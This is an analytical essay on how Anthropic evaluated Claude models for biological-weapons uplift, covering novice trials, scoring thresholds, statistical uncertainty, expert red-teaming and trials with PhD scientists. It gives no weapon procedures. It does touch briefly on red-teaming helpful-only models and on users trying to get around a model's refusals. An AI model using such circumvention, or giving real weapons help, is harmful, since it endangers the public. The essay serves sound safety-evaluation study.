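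This smaller trial provides some support for the main ones. Anthropic did not report a significance test for the February or May results in its system cards, but in this trial it found that the advantage of a model without safeguards was hard to attribute to chance. It did not name the model, so the result can't be counted as evidence about Opus 4 in particular.

### What is missing from the published designs

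Anthropic called both the February trials and the May trial "controlled", which means that they had a comparison group, but not necessarily that people were assigned to groups at random. Neither system card mentions random assignment. RAND used it because it removes any systematic reason for one group to be more able than another. If Anthropic let people choose their group, or filled one group before starting the next, the more motivated participants could have ended up with Claude. In May, the groups could also have differed because Anthropic used two recruiting companies, and it did not report how many people from each company were in each group. Anthropic may well have assigned everyone at random and left the detail out, but readers can't confirm that.

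Anthropic also did not report whether Deloitte's graders were *blinded*, that is, prevented from knowing which plans came from people with access to Claude. Without blinding, graders' expectations could affect their scores. A specialist who already believes that AI is dangerous might read an AI-assisted plan generously, while a sceptical one might search it harder for mistakes. Even with the labels removed, graders might recognise some AI-assisted plans, since text copied from a chatbot often has a distinctive style.

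The number of graders is also missing, as is any measure of how often they agreed. Both matter because RAND's scores shifted noticeably after its specialists discussed them. A detailed rubric probably leaves less room for such shifts than RAND's nine-point scale did, but it can't remove them entirely, because graders still have to judge whether a written step earns the marks.

The February card contains no group sizes, and the May card contains only a range of eight to ten. This range leaves some uncertainty about how much one unusual participant could have affected an average. One person who scores 40 points higher raises the average by five points in a group of eight and by four in a group of ten.

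The Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups almost certainly shared a control group, though Anthropic did not say so outright. It published only one control score, and both ratios are consistent with that score after rounding. Sharing a control group is a sensible way to save participants, but it makes both ratios depend on the same eight to ten people. If those people were weaker than average, the trial would overstate the uplift from both models. For example, if the control group had averaged 28% instead of 25%, the ratios would have been 2.25 instead of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.5 instead of 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

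The jailbreak trial may overlap with the Opus 4 trial too. Anthropic published both in May 2025, and the jailbreak trial's groups of eight fall within the range of group sizes it gave for Opus 4. If the two trials shared a control group, weak control participants would have made Claude look more helpful in both, and the jailbreak trial would be a less independent check. Anthropic did not report whether anyone took part in both.

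## How much can the uplift scores show?

The uplift scores are good evidence that Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans. They can't show whether it helped more than Anthropic considered acceptable, because the trial was too small and the scores could not have reached one of the company's two thresholds. They are also a doubtful guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory. In the largest public laboratory trial, which appeared in February 2026, novices with language models completed the work no more often than novices without them.

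### Anthropic's danger thresholds

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set two thresholds for the uplift ratio. A ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not say how risky ratios between the two would be. It listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as an alternative to the ratio of 5, but did not define the term.

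According to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic had *pre-registered* a different criterion, committing in advance to the rule that an average score of 80% in the group with Claude would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. Anthropic derived the two ratios from further threat analysis for a "real-world" uplift trial, presumably one in which participants would have to do the work instead of describing it. It then applied similar thresholds to written plans, and called this conservative because a written trial leaves out much of what a real attacker would have to do.

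A rubric score is not a probability of success, so a model that makes plans 2.8 times better could improve a real attacker's chances by more or less than that. The argument seems to be that the improvement would be smaller because a real attacker faces obstacles Claude can't remove, which is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose a project had three steps, and a novice had a 25% chance of getting each one right alone and a 63% chance with Claude. The novice would complete all three about 1.6% of the time alone and 25% of the time with Claude, which is 16 times as often, although the ratio at each step is only about 2.5.

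If there is also a fourth step that no novice can do, with or without Claude, both chances fall to zero and Claude adds nothing. A written trial could therefore understate or overstate the real effect, depending on which obstacles remain. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in reality, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which neither card includes.

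### The ceiling on the ratio

The control group in the May 2025 trial averaged 25%. If nobody can score more than 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, and a ratio of 5 would have required an average of 125%.

| Average with Claude, if the control group averages 25% | Uplift ratio | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 2.53 | Claude Opus 4's result |
| 70% | 2.8 | Upper limit of acceptable risk |
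| 80% | 3.2 | Criterion pre-registered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 100% | 4 | Highest possible ratio |
| 125% | 5 | Significant additional risk |

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research institute Epoch AI, pointed out the problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores, so they allowed that the threshold might make sense if scores could exceed 100%. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic reports the rubric scores as percentages.

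The "raw uplift" of 0.8 may not solve the problem. If it means the difference between the two averages, the most that any model could have achieved was 0.75, and Opus 4 achieved 0.38. Ho and Berg suggested another definition, the difference divided by the score of the group with the model. Under that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 5, which would explain why Anthropic treated the two as equivalent, but the highest possible value is still 0.75.

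A third possibility is that Anthropic was restating its earlier criterion, an average score of 80% with Claude. That score was at least achievable, and the average with Opus 4 was 17 points below it.

Responding to the objection about the 125% score, an Anthropic employee said the company measured uplift in many ways and knew this metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out". The reply is reasonable but incomplete. The unreachable threshold probably did little harm in May, because the decision about Opus 4 depended on the lower one.

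However, the ceiling also affects the lower threshold. If a control group averaged 36%, the ratio could not exceed 2.8 even if everyone with Claude wrote a perfect plan. Read literally, the threshold would then require Anthropic to call the risk acceptable. A control group could reach 36% because Anthropic recruited more skilled people or because ordinary search tools had improved. The 80% criterion avoids this problem because it depends only on how good the plans with Claude are, but it would count a high score as dangerous even if the control group had done equally well.

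### How uncertain is the figure of 2.53?

Anthropic published the two averages as 63% ± 13% and 25% ± 13% but did not define the ± sign. The precision of the averages depends on that definition. Suppose 13 points is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, and each group had nine people, the middle of Anthropic's range of eight to ten. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, would then be 13 divided by the square root of nine, or about 4.3 points.

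That error is 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. Squaring these two relative errors, adding them, and taking the square root gives about 0.186, which is approximately the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.44. Dividing and multiplying the ratio, 2.53, by that factor gives a 95% range of about 1.8 to 3.6.

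| If "± 13%" means | Standard error of each average | Approximate 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three ranges include 2.8. The first two are believable, but the last is almost certainly wrong because it would require a standard deviation of 39 points. With an average of 25%, that would mean a few nearly perfect plans among many nearly worthless ones, but every plan in the trial had critical failures.

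The evidence that Opus 4 raised scores at all is strong under either reading of the ± figure. The 38-point difference has a 95% range of about 26 to 50 points if the ± figure is a standard deviation, and 20 to 56 if it is a 95% interval. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap of that size, though these ranges don't account for possible flaws in the trial's design.

The trial was too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. Even if the ± figure is a standard deviation, Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people per group for a 95% range around 2.53 that excluded 2.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average was low and the same error in points is a much larger share of a low average. Adding people to that group would therefore have been the most efficient way to make the ratio more precise.

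Claude Sonnet 4's ratio was 1.70. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the same method gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the 2.8 limit, which supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. If they are 95% intervals, the range extends to about 3.0, and the trial alone could not quite rule out a ratio above the limit for Sonnet 4 either.

### Why Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards anyway

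Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold of 2.8, which would have cleared the model if applied literally. Anthropic instead called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It did not publish a range for the ratio or explain how close was too close. But its policy required it to rule out the dangerous capability before using weaker safeguards, and a result just below the limit, from groups of eight to ten people, couldn't do that.

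The 80% criterion would have led to a similar conclusion. Anthropic had said that an average below 50% suggested several key steps were wrong, and Opus 4's 63% fell between that level and the 80% that would indicate danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averages of 50% and 57% weren't below 50% either, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2. So the scores alone don't explain why the two models got different safeguards.

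Other tests had made Anthropic more worried about Opus 4. In two long virology tasks, developed with outside specialists, the model did the design and planning without a novice directing it. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% would count as evidence of it, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Both scores are based on the best of several attempts, so they probably overstate how well the model would do on a single try.

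One of these scores was above the level Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in, but the company said only that the results increased its concern. It evidently didn't consider one automated task sufficient proof. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two tasks. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the rule-in level, but they were also too high to rule the capability out under its scheme.

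Some results gave less cause for concern. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions that Deloitte had written about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, had done about as well, with a score that Anthropic reported as 17 in February and 18 in May. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. On a public set of laboratory-knowledge questions, Opus 4 matched or beat people in three of four categories but was much worse at interpreting figures.

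Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model directly, reported substantially more risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic also wrote that several outside partners found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The uplift trial was therefore one part of a mixed body of evidence, and Anthropic has not said how much weight it gave each part.

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The two judgments are consistent, because danger can remain a real possibility even when weak tests do not establish it.

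A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticises Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for rarely explaining why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. This criticism barely applies to the Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic did not claim that the results showed safety. It applies better to Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said remained below the thresholds of concern without explaining why scores in the middle zone were low enough.

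### What the new rubric changed

Deloitte's updated rubric reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift ratio from about 2.1 to 1.53, which cut the advantage over the control group from roughly 110% to 53%. Anthropic's brief account suggests that Deloitte regraded the original plans. If so, the new rubric alone removed about half of the apparent benefit.

Anthropic did not publish the regraded averages, and very different changes could have produced the new ratio. Participants from Sepal AI originally averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it. If everyone had gained 25 points under the new rubric, perhaps for easy steps, the averages would have become 49% and 75%. The ratio would be 1.53, but Claude would still have added 26 points, and the average with Claude would have been close to the 80% criterion. The ratio would also be about 1.53 if the control group had stayed at 24% and the Claude group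 had fallen to about 37%, which would mean Deloitte had judged much of Claude's apparent help to be worthless.

Only the second possibility would be reassuring. Readers can't tell the two apart from a ratio, which is a good reason to publish averages as well.

The rubric also matters for the verdict on Opus 4, because Anthropic kept the same thresholds when Deloitte changed the marking. If the old rubric had inflated Opus 4's ratio as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the result would have been about 3.5, above the limit of 2.8, instead of 2.53. Nobody knows whether it would have, since the change may have affected weaker plans more than stronger ones. But the limit represents the same standard across tests only if the rubric stays the same or Anthropic adjusts the limit with it.

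On the new rubric, the ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The first increase is much smaller than the change that regrading caused, and with groups this small it could easily be chance. The larger increase for Opus 4 is reasonable evidence of a real improvement, particularly as Opus 4 also did better than Sonnet 4 in the same trial. However, Anthropic recruited participants differently in the two rounds.

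### OpenAI's larger trial

The closest precedent is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which studied GPT-4, then one of the company's leading models. Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and graded the answers. Casagrande, who had complained in December 2023 that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison, co-wrote the paper.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4 as well. Each person did five separate research tasks, covering stages from an initial idea to the release of a weapon. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the first expert's scores.

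| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 25 | 8 to 10 |
| Participants | Biologists with PhDs; students | Novices |
| Assignment to groups | Random | Not reported |
| Blinded grading | Yes | Not reported |
| Time allowed | 5 hours | Up to two days |
| Work graded | Five separate tasks | One complete plan |
| Model without refusals | Biologists only | Yes |
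| Average gain | 0.25 out of 10 for students, 0.88 for biologists | 38 percentage points with Opus 4 |

The gains in the table for OpenAI are in accuracy, which measured whether an answer included the key steps. They were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a study that tests many differences is likely to find one that looks significant by chance. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

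OpenAI's design was better in most respects. It disqualified anyone in the control group who used a chatbot or a search engine's AI features, so "internet only" had a clear meaning. Groups of 25 also give averages with standard errors about 40% smaller than groups of nine, if individual scores vary equally. Even so, OpenAI wrote that it could detect only very large effects.

Anthropic's smaller trial produced a clearer result because its effect was much larger. Opus 4 was a newer model that could search the web, and its users had more time, while OpenAI gave GPT-4 no tools. The students in OpenAI's study also had the ordinary version of GPT-4, and some spent a lot of their time trying to get around its refusals. Their small gain is therefore weak evidence of what novices could do with a model that never refused.

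The marking may also have contributed. Under OpenAI's accuracy rubric, someone who missed an early step received no credit in that category for later steps that depended on it. This reflects how a real project can fail, and it makes points harder to earn. Anthropic has not said whether Deloitte's rubric worked the same way. If it did not, a plan could score 63% even if a missed early step made it unworkable.

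OpenAI also struggled to decide how much uplift would be dangerous. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The company warned against relying too much on significance tests, which mainly guard against false alarms. For a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. That argument also supports Anthropic's caution about Opus 4, since waiting for proof that the ratio was above 2.8 could have meant releasing a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

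### Do better plans lead to better laboratory work?

Anthropic later reported, in a September 2025 post, that trial participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's. This makes the trial's scores somewhat more meaningful, because Claude had helped people avoid some fatal errors, though not all, as well as earn points for detail.

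Tacit knowledge partly determines whether fewer errors on paper would help in the lab. People who disagree about its importance may mean different things by the term. One kind is physical skill that people acquire by doing the work, such as steady technique or recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. Ho and Berg call this *somatic* tacit knowledge. Another kind is practical advice that experienced scientists know but leave out of published instructions. A language model could plausibly supply much of the second kind, especially if someone has written it down somewhere obscure, but users would still have to practise the physical skills themselves.

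Ho and Berg accepted that written trials do not test physical skill or laboratory access, two obstacles that sceptics cite among their main reasons for doubting that AI makes biological weapons much easier to obtain. They thought sceptics might be exaggerating both obstacles. Virologists did not seem to regard physical skill as substantially more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that resolving the dispute would probably require trials of real laboratory work.

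Early trials of that kind were too small to help much. Anthropic's pilot in 2024 had only eight participants. Another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. It also had too few people for a statistically significant result, although its authors thought it was useful in itself to watch how people worked with the model.

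Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without language models, pre-registered the study and had independent judges assess the results. Only 5.2% of participants with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study of novices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This trial fits that description and may well be the same study.

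The result casts serious doubt on the uplift ratio as a measure of real ability, because models from the same period as Claude Opus 4 produced no visible improvement in the most important outcome. It also suggests that laboratory work is a larger barrier than it appeared to be in Anthropic's pilot, which used basic tasks.

Still, 153 people is a small sample when almost everyone fails. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence, as did five of the 76 without. If three more people with a model had finished, the ratio of completion rates would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.8. A calculation like the one for Opus 4 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the observed ratio. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't exclude a moderate one. It also shows that a few novices can complete the sequence without AI, which matters because an attacker may need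 to succeed only once.

A laboratory trial also measures only part of an attacker's task. Ho and Berg had warned that such studies could overstate the danger by giving participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if they were shorter than a real attempt and their participants less determined. Claude might help most with choosing an approach and planning how to get what that approach requires. Anthropic's written trial tested that kind of help, which a trial of bench work mostly leaves out.

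Results were very different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

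The two studies suggest that Anthropic was right to call its use of the thresholds conservative, at least for bench work. Models can greatly improve what novices produce on a computer without noticeably improving what they achieve in a laboratory. The laboratory result may not hold for later models or more practised users. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. People who learn to use the same models better could gain more from them.

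## What did specialists conclude from questioning Claude directly?

In February 2025, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saw no need for ASL-3 safeguards. By May they had questioned Claude Opus 4 and reported substantially more risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On two other tests that specialists helped write, Opus 4 did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on long virology tasks but no better on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons.

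### How Deloitte questioned the models

In each round, Deloitte's staff spent three days in long conversations with Claude. They tried various scenarios to find where an attacker would get stuck and how the model's help failed. They tested both helpful-only and standard versions, but Anthropic published one overall finding for each model, so readers can't tell how much difference the refusals made.

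Three days is fairly short. At eight hours a day, Deloitte would have needed at least five people to pass the 100 hours that Anthropic had called for in 2023, and Anthropic did not report how many took part. The May round also covered two models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which may have left less time for each. But Deloitte had bought Gryphon Scientific, the firm that questioned Claude in 2023, so its staff may have needed less time to learn how to get good answers.

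Anthropic set no pass mark. It asked the experts for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use. That question is very close to the decision the company had to make, much closer than any test score, but it is hard to answer without a control group. The experts had to decide for themselves what "meaningfully" meant, and two who read the same conversation could reasonably disagree.

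### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Deloitte's experts found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes gave more accurate and relevant information than its predecessor. The newer model still made critical errors that would have prevented success in the real world, and Anthropic took the results to suggest that it did not warrant ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) called the experts' conclusions "mixed". Some saw improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of making a weapon, while others thought its planning contained too many critical failures for an attack to succeed from start to finish. Both groups could be right, because a model can get better at several steps and still make an error at another that causes the whole attempt to fail.

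In May, outside red-teamers found that Opus 4 gave more accurate and comprehensive answers in some areas but still performed poorly in other key parts of the process. Deloitte's experts considered the increase in risk substantial. They also saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and rated it about equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic said the remaining errors in the February round "would have prevented real-world success". In the May round, it said they would have done so "for many actors", which leaves open the possibility that some attackers could notice and correct them. This small change in wording does not support a strong conclusion, since Anthropic used the same words for Sonnet 4, a model it considered much less worrying.

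Anthropic's report on the new safeguards says that some outside partners found Opus 4 qualitatively different from earlier models. It does not name them or give an example of the difference, and their testing may not have been limited to biology. The report also mentions more concerning behaviour in expert sessions and better use of tools in work with many steps. This suggests the partners may have noticed that the model could carry out longer tasks, not just that it knew more facts.

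### The 33 questions

Anthropic used Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons to track the models' knowledge across versions. In summer 2024, three groups of people provided scores for comparison: novices with STEM degrees, intermediates with degrees in a relevant subject, and experts with relevant PhDs. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question.

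The threshold was 27 questions on which a model matched or beat the human experts. Anthropic treated the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice", assuming that a novice with access to it could answer as well as it did. This is cautious, since the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often failed to get the models' best answers.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored 17. The gap to the threshold may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic reported only the questions on which the models did better than experts, but ties also count toward the threshold.

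Anthropic did not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 17 out of 33 in February to 18 in May. Graders might have marked new answers or marked the old ones again. The one-point change is as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 18 and Opus 4's 17, so the test can't show which model knew more. Graders' verdicts could also have changed on several questions, because four changes in the model's favour and three against it would still have raised the score by only one.

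Chance adds more uncertainty. If one treats the 33 questions as a sample of those Deloitte could have asked, a score of 17 has a 95% range of about 11 to 23. Opus 4 was clearly below 27, but the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Anthropic warned about unreliable grading only for these questions, not for the uplift trial, although Deloitte's specialists graded both. Inconsistent grading is less likely to explain the uplift trial's result, because the gap between the groups was much larger.

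### The long virology tasks

In the long virology tasks, the model worked through a connected series of steps by itself, using software tools. Anthropic developed the first task with SecureBio and Deloitte. By May there were two tasks, and the scientific contractor Signature Science had joined the work. Each task had a design part and a part in which the model wrote laboratory procedures. The February version had 13 steps, and full success required getting all of them right.

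In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, between the 50% threshold for ruling out ASL-3 capability and the 80% threshold for evidence of it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% in May.

The February and May scores are not on the same scale, because either the task or the scoring changed. In May, Anthropic described Sonnet 4's 55% and 63.5% as slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have scored below 55% on the first task and below 63.5% on the second, even though Anthropic had reported 69.7% for it in February. On the May scale, Opus 4 was more than 28 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the first task, over twice the 13.3-point gap between the published figures of 69.7% and 83%.

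Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with the slightly updated Claude Opus 4.1, breaks the scores down. On the first task, Opus 4 scored 98% for design and 85% for procedures. On the second, it scored 91% and 79%. Multiplying each pair gives about 83% and 72%, so Anthropic probably calculated the overall scores this way. Under that formula, excellent designs can't make up for poor procedures, and even 90% on both parts would give only 81% overall.

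Opus 4's advantage over the earlier models came mainly from the design part. It had more room to improve at writing procedures, which is closer to practical laboratory work, than at design. This fits the experts' impression that the model had become much more useful in some areas but remained weak in others.

Opus 4's 83% is the best of five attempts. The 72% is a "pass@5" score, which usually means the share of problems a model solves at least once in five tries. If the problems were all equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solved about 22% of them on a single try would reach 72% in five. If it always solved some problems and never solved the others, its single-try score would also be 72%. Anthropic did not publish the single-try score, which could be anywhere from about 22% to 72%.

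A novice who can't recognise the correct answer gains little from having it among five answers. Anthropic made this argument about another set of biology questions, for which it considered the average score more faithful than the best one. The best score is sensible for ruling out danger, because it is reassuring when a model fails even on its best attempt, but a high best score is weaker evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

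Opus 4's 83% was also only three points above the 80% line. Opus 4.1 scored 86% on the first task but 67% on the second, five points below the model it replaced. Anthropic attributed such dips to expected fluctuations. If dips of that size are normal, a three-point margin is weak evidence that Opus 4 was reliably above the line.

Later models scored above the cutoff on both tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 89% and 88% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 84.5% and 91.2%. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that even a rule-in result does not automatically mean a model has reached a capability threshold, which fits how it had treated Opus 4's 83%. Anthropic also wrote in September 2025 that Claude could not yet do science autonomously at an expert level, so it evidently did not equate success on these prepared tasks with the ability to run a real project.

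### Expert judgment and test scores

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's experts | No need for ASL-3 | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Substantially more risk in some parts |
| Questions answered better than experts | 17 or 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% (February scoring) | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
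| Safeguards at release | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

Anthropic's decision matched the experts' view of all three models. The 33 questions did not distinguish between the models, and the long tasks left Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme called for more evaluation. Deloitte's reports are a plausible reason the company felt able to release those two models under ASL-2, but they can't have been the only reason, since the May uplift trial also separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4.

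Deloitte's results are harder to explain. Its staff saw a substantial change in Opus 4 when they talked to it, but the questions they had written showed none. The model may have become better at helping with a series of connected problems, which separate questions would mostly miss. Or it may have made a stronger impression because it was more fluent and confident. The long tasks favour the first explanation, because they also showed a large improvement and Anthropic ran them as automated tests.

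Experts can also judge how much an error matters. Some wrong answers are ones any competent user would correct, while others would make the project fail. A rubric can distinguish them only if its author anticipated the error.

For Opus 4, the experts' reports and the long tasks both suggested greater danger. The agreement is less persuasive because Deloitte had helped write the tasks, so the two sources were not fully separate. Anthropic also shares its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers, and it did not report whether the experts had seen the test results before reaching their conclusions. Even so, a credible warning from specialists made it difficult to rule out the dangerous capability, and a middling score on an unreliable set of questions could not outweigh that warning.

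Expert sessions are hard to compare fairly, because if a second group asks different questions and reaches a different conclusion, the reason could be the model or the experts. The sessions also take time, so a company may not want to run them for every release. Anthropic skipped them for Opus 4.1 because its policy did not require new tests for such a small update, and ran only automated tests that could give "rapid, reproducible results". For Opus 4.5, it used expert questioning to investigate the ASL-4 threshold and relied on automated tests for ASL-3.

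Automated tests make it easier to follow changes over time, but only if the developer keeps the scoring fixed, as the shifting scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Ho and Berg considered publicly described benchmarks the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison between companies. Deloitte's questions and the long virology tasks are private, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a rival's model is more or less dangerous than Claude.

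Expert judgment becomes more important as models become too capable for the automated tests. In September 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, criticised Anthropic for relying too heavily on the subjective judgment of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. The review concerned a much later model and the threshold for novel weapons, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It recommended consulting more experts and developing new automated tests, since slow human assessments may be out of date by the time they are finished.

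## How is Claude tested for help to trained biologists?

In May 2025, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning Claude Opus 4 about designing biological weapons. Anthropic reported that the model gave the expert some uplift in at least one area, but was not a real improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall. Over the next year, Anthropic added expert panels, team exercises and trials with PhD scientists, and its conclusions became less reassuring. By June 2026, it believed that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon, but could not replace most of the rare specialists the team would need.

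Anthropic turned to testing trained users partly because tests with novices had stopped changing its decisions. It now assumes its strongest models can help people with basic training unless it finds compelling evidence otherwise, so those models get ASL-3 safeguards. It still had to decide whether those safeguards were enough for a model that might also help scientists or a state.

### Why trained users are harder to test

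The novices in the acquisition trials knew little biology, so if one of them wrote a good plan, Claude had probably helped a lot. A PhD biologist could write the same plan with much less help. To measure uplift for trained users, testers need a control group with equal training and a task that is too hard to complete with only that training and the internet.

A flawed plan is also less reassuring when it comes from a trained user, who may notice and correct the mistakes.

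Plans for novel weapons are the hardest to grade because graders can't check each step against a published method. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that it could not directly assess whether the model's biological designs would work, because it could not test them in reality. Graders have to predict from a document whether a design would work.

Anthropic also can't recruit the people it is most worried about. Its trials instead use scientists without weapons experience, who usually work for about 16 hours. They stand in for weapons programmes that may have laboratories, secret knowledge and years to work. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of such programmes, partly because information about them is restricted.

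The table lists the main studies. Experts rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's).

| Model and study | Participants | Comparison and time | Result | Threshold and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025: expert questioning | One bioengineering and biosecurity expert | No control group; 2 days | Some uplift in at least one place; no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Expert's judgment; released under ASL-3 |
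| Opus 4.5, November 2025: virology trial designed by Deloitte | 21 PhD-level biologists | 10 with Claude, 11 with internet only; 16 hours over 4 days | Average score 66.8%; uplift ratio 1.97; 5.8 critical failures | Ratio above 2 or fewer than 4.5 failures; neither met |
| Opus 4.5: expert questioning | One bioengineering and biosecurity expert | No control group; 2 days | Some credible creative ideas; fewer critical errors | Expert's report; "early warning sign" |
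| Opus 4.6, February 2026: virology trial | 10 PhD-level biologists with Claude | 6 others with internet only; 16 hours | 6.6 critical failures | ASL-4 threshold not crossed |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026: virology trial | 12 PhD-level biologists with Claude | Same 6 controls; 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 failures; not met |
| Mythos Preview: expert panel | More than a dozen specialists | No control group | Median uplift rating 2; nobody gave 4 | A third of experts, and at least three, give 4; not met |
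| Mythos Preview: weapon-scenario trial, graded by outside experts | 10 PhD-level biologists | All with Claude; up to 16 hours | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | One such plan, distinguishable from earlier models' results; not met |
| Mythos 5, June 2026: internal panel and Deloitte panel | Biology and chemistry specialists | No control group | Strongest model the experts had evaluated | No numerical threshold; CB-2 not crossed |
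| Mythos 5: weapon-scenario trial | Five teams of three | All with Claude | Moderate to high uplift reported for most steps; critical gaps in every plan | No numerical threshold; CB-2 not crossed |
| Mythos 5: chemistry trial, graded by outside experts | 10 PhD chemists | 7 with Claude, 3 with internet only | Moderate uplift | No numerical threshold; CB-2 not crossed |
| Mythos 5: crop-protection exercise run with Frontier Design | Six PhD biologists, each with a language-model expert | All with Claude; 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Strongest single sign of CB-2 ability |
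| Mythos 5.1, September 2026: expert panel | Biology and chemistry specialists | No control group | Median uplift rating 2 in biology; two chemists gave 3 and one gave 0 | CB-2 not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1: crop-protection exercise run with Frontier Design | Five PhD biologists, each with a language-model expert | All with Claude; 16 hours | Specialists marginally ahead | Generalists largely overcame the gap; CB-2 not crossed |

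### The virology trial

The trial that Deloitte designed produced the most precise numbers. In it, PhD-level biologists wrote a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus whose method was already public. Graders scored the work on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 possible critical failures.

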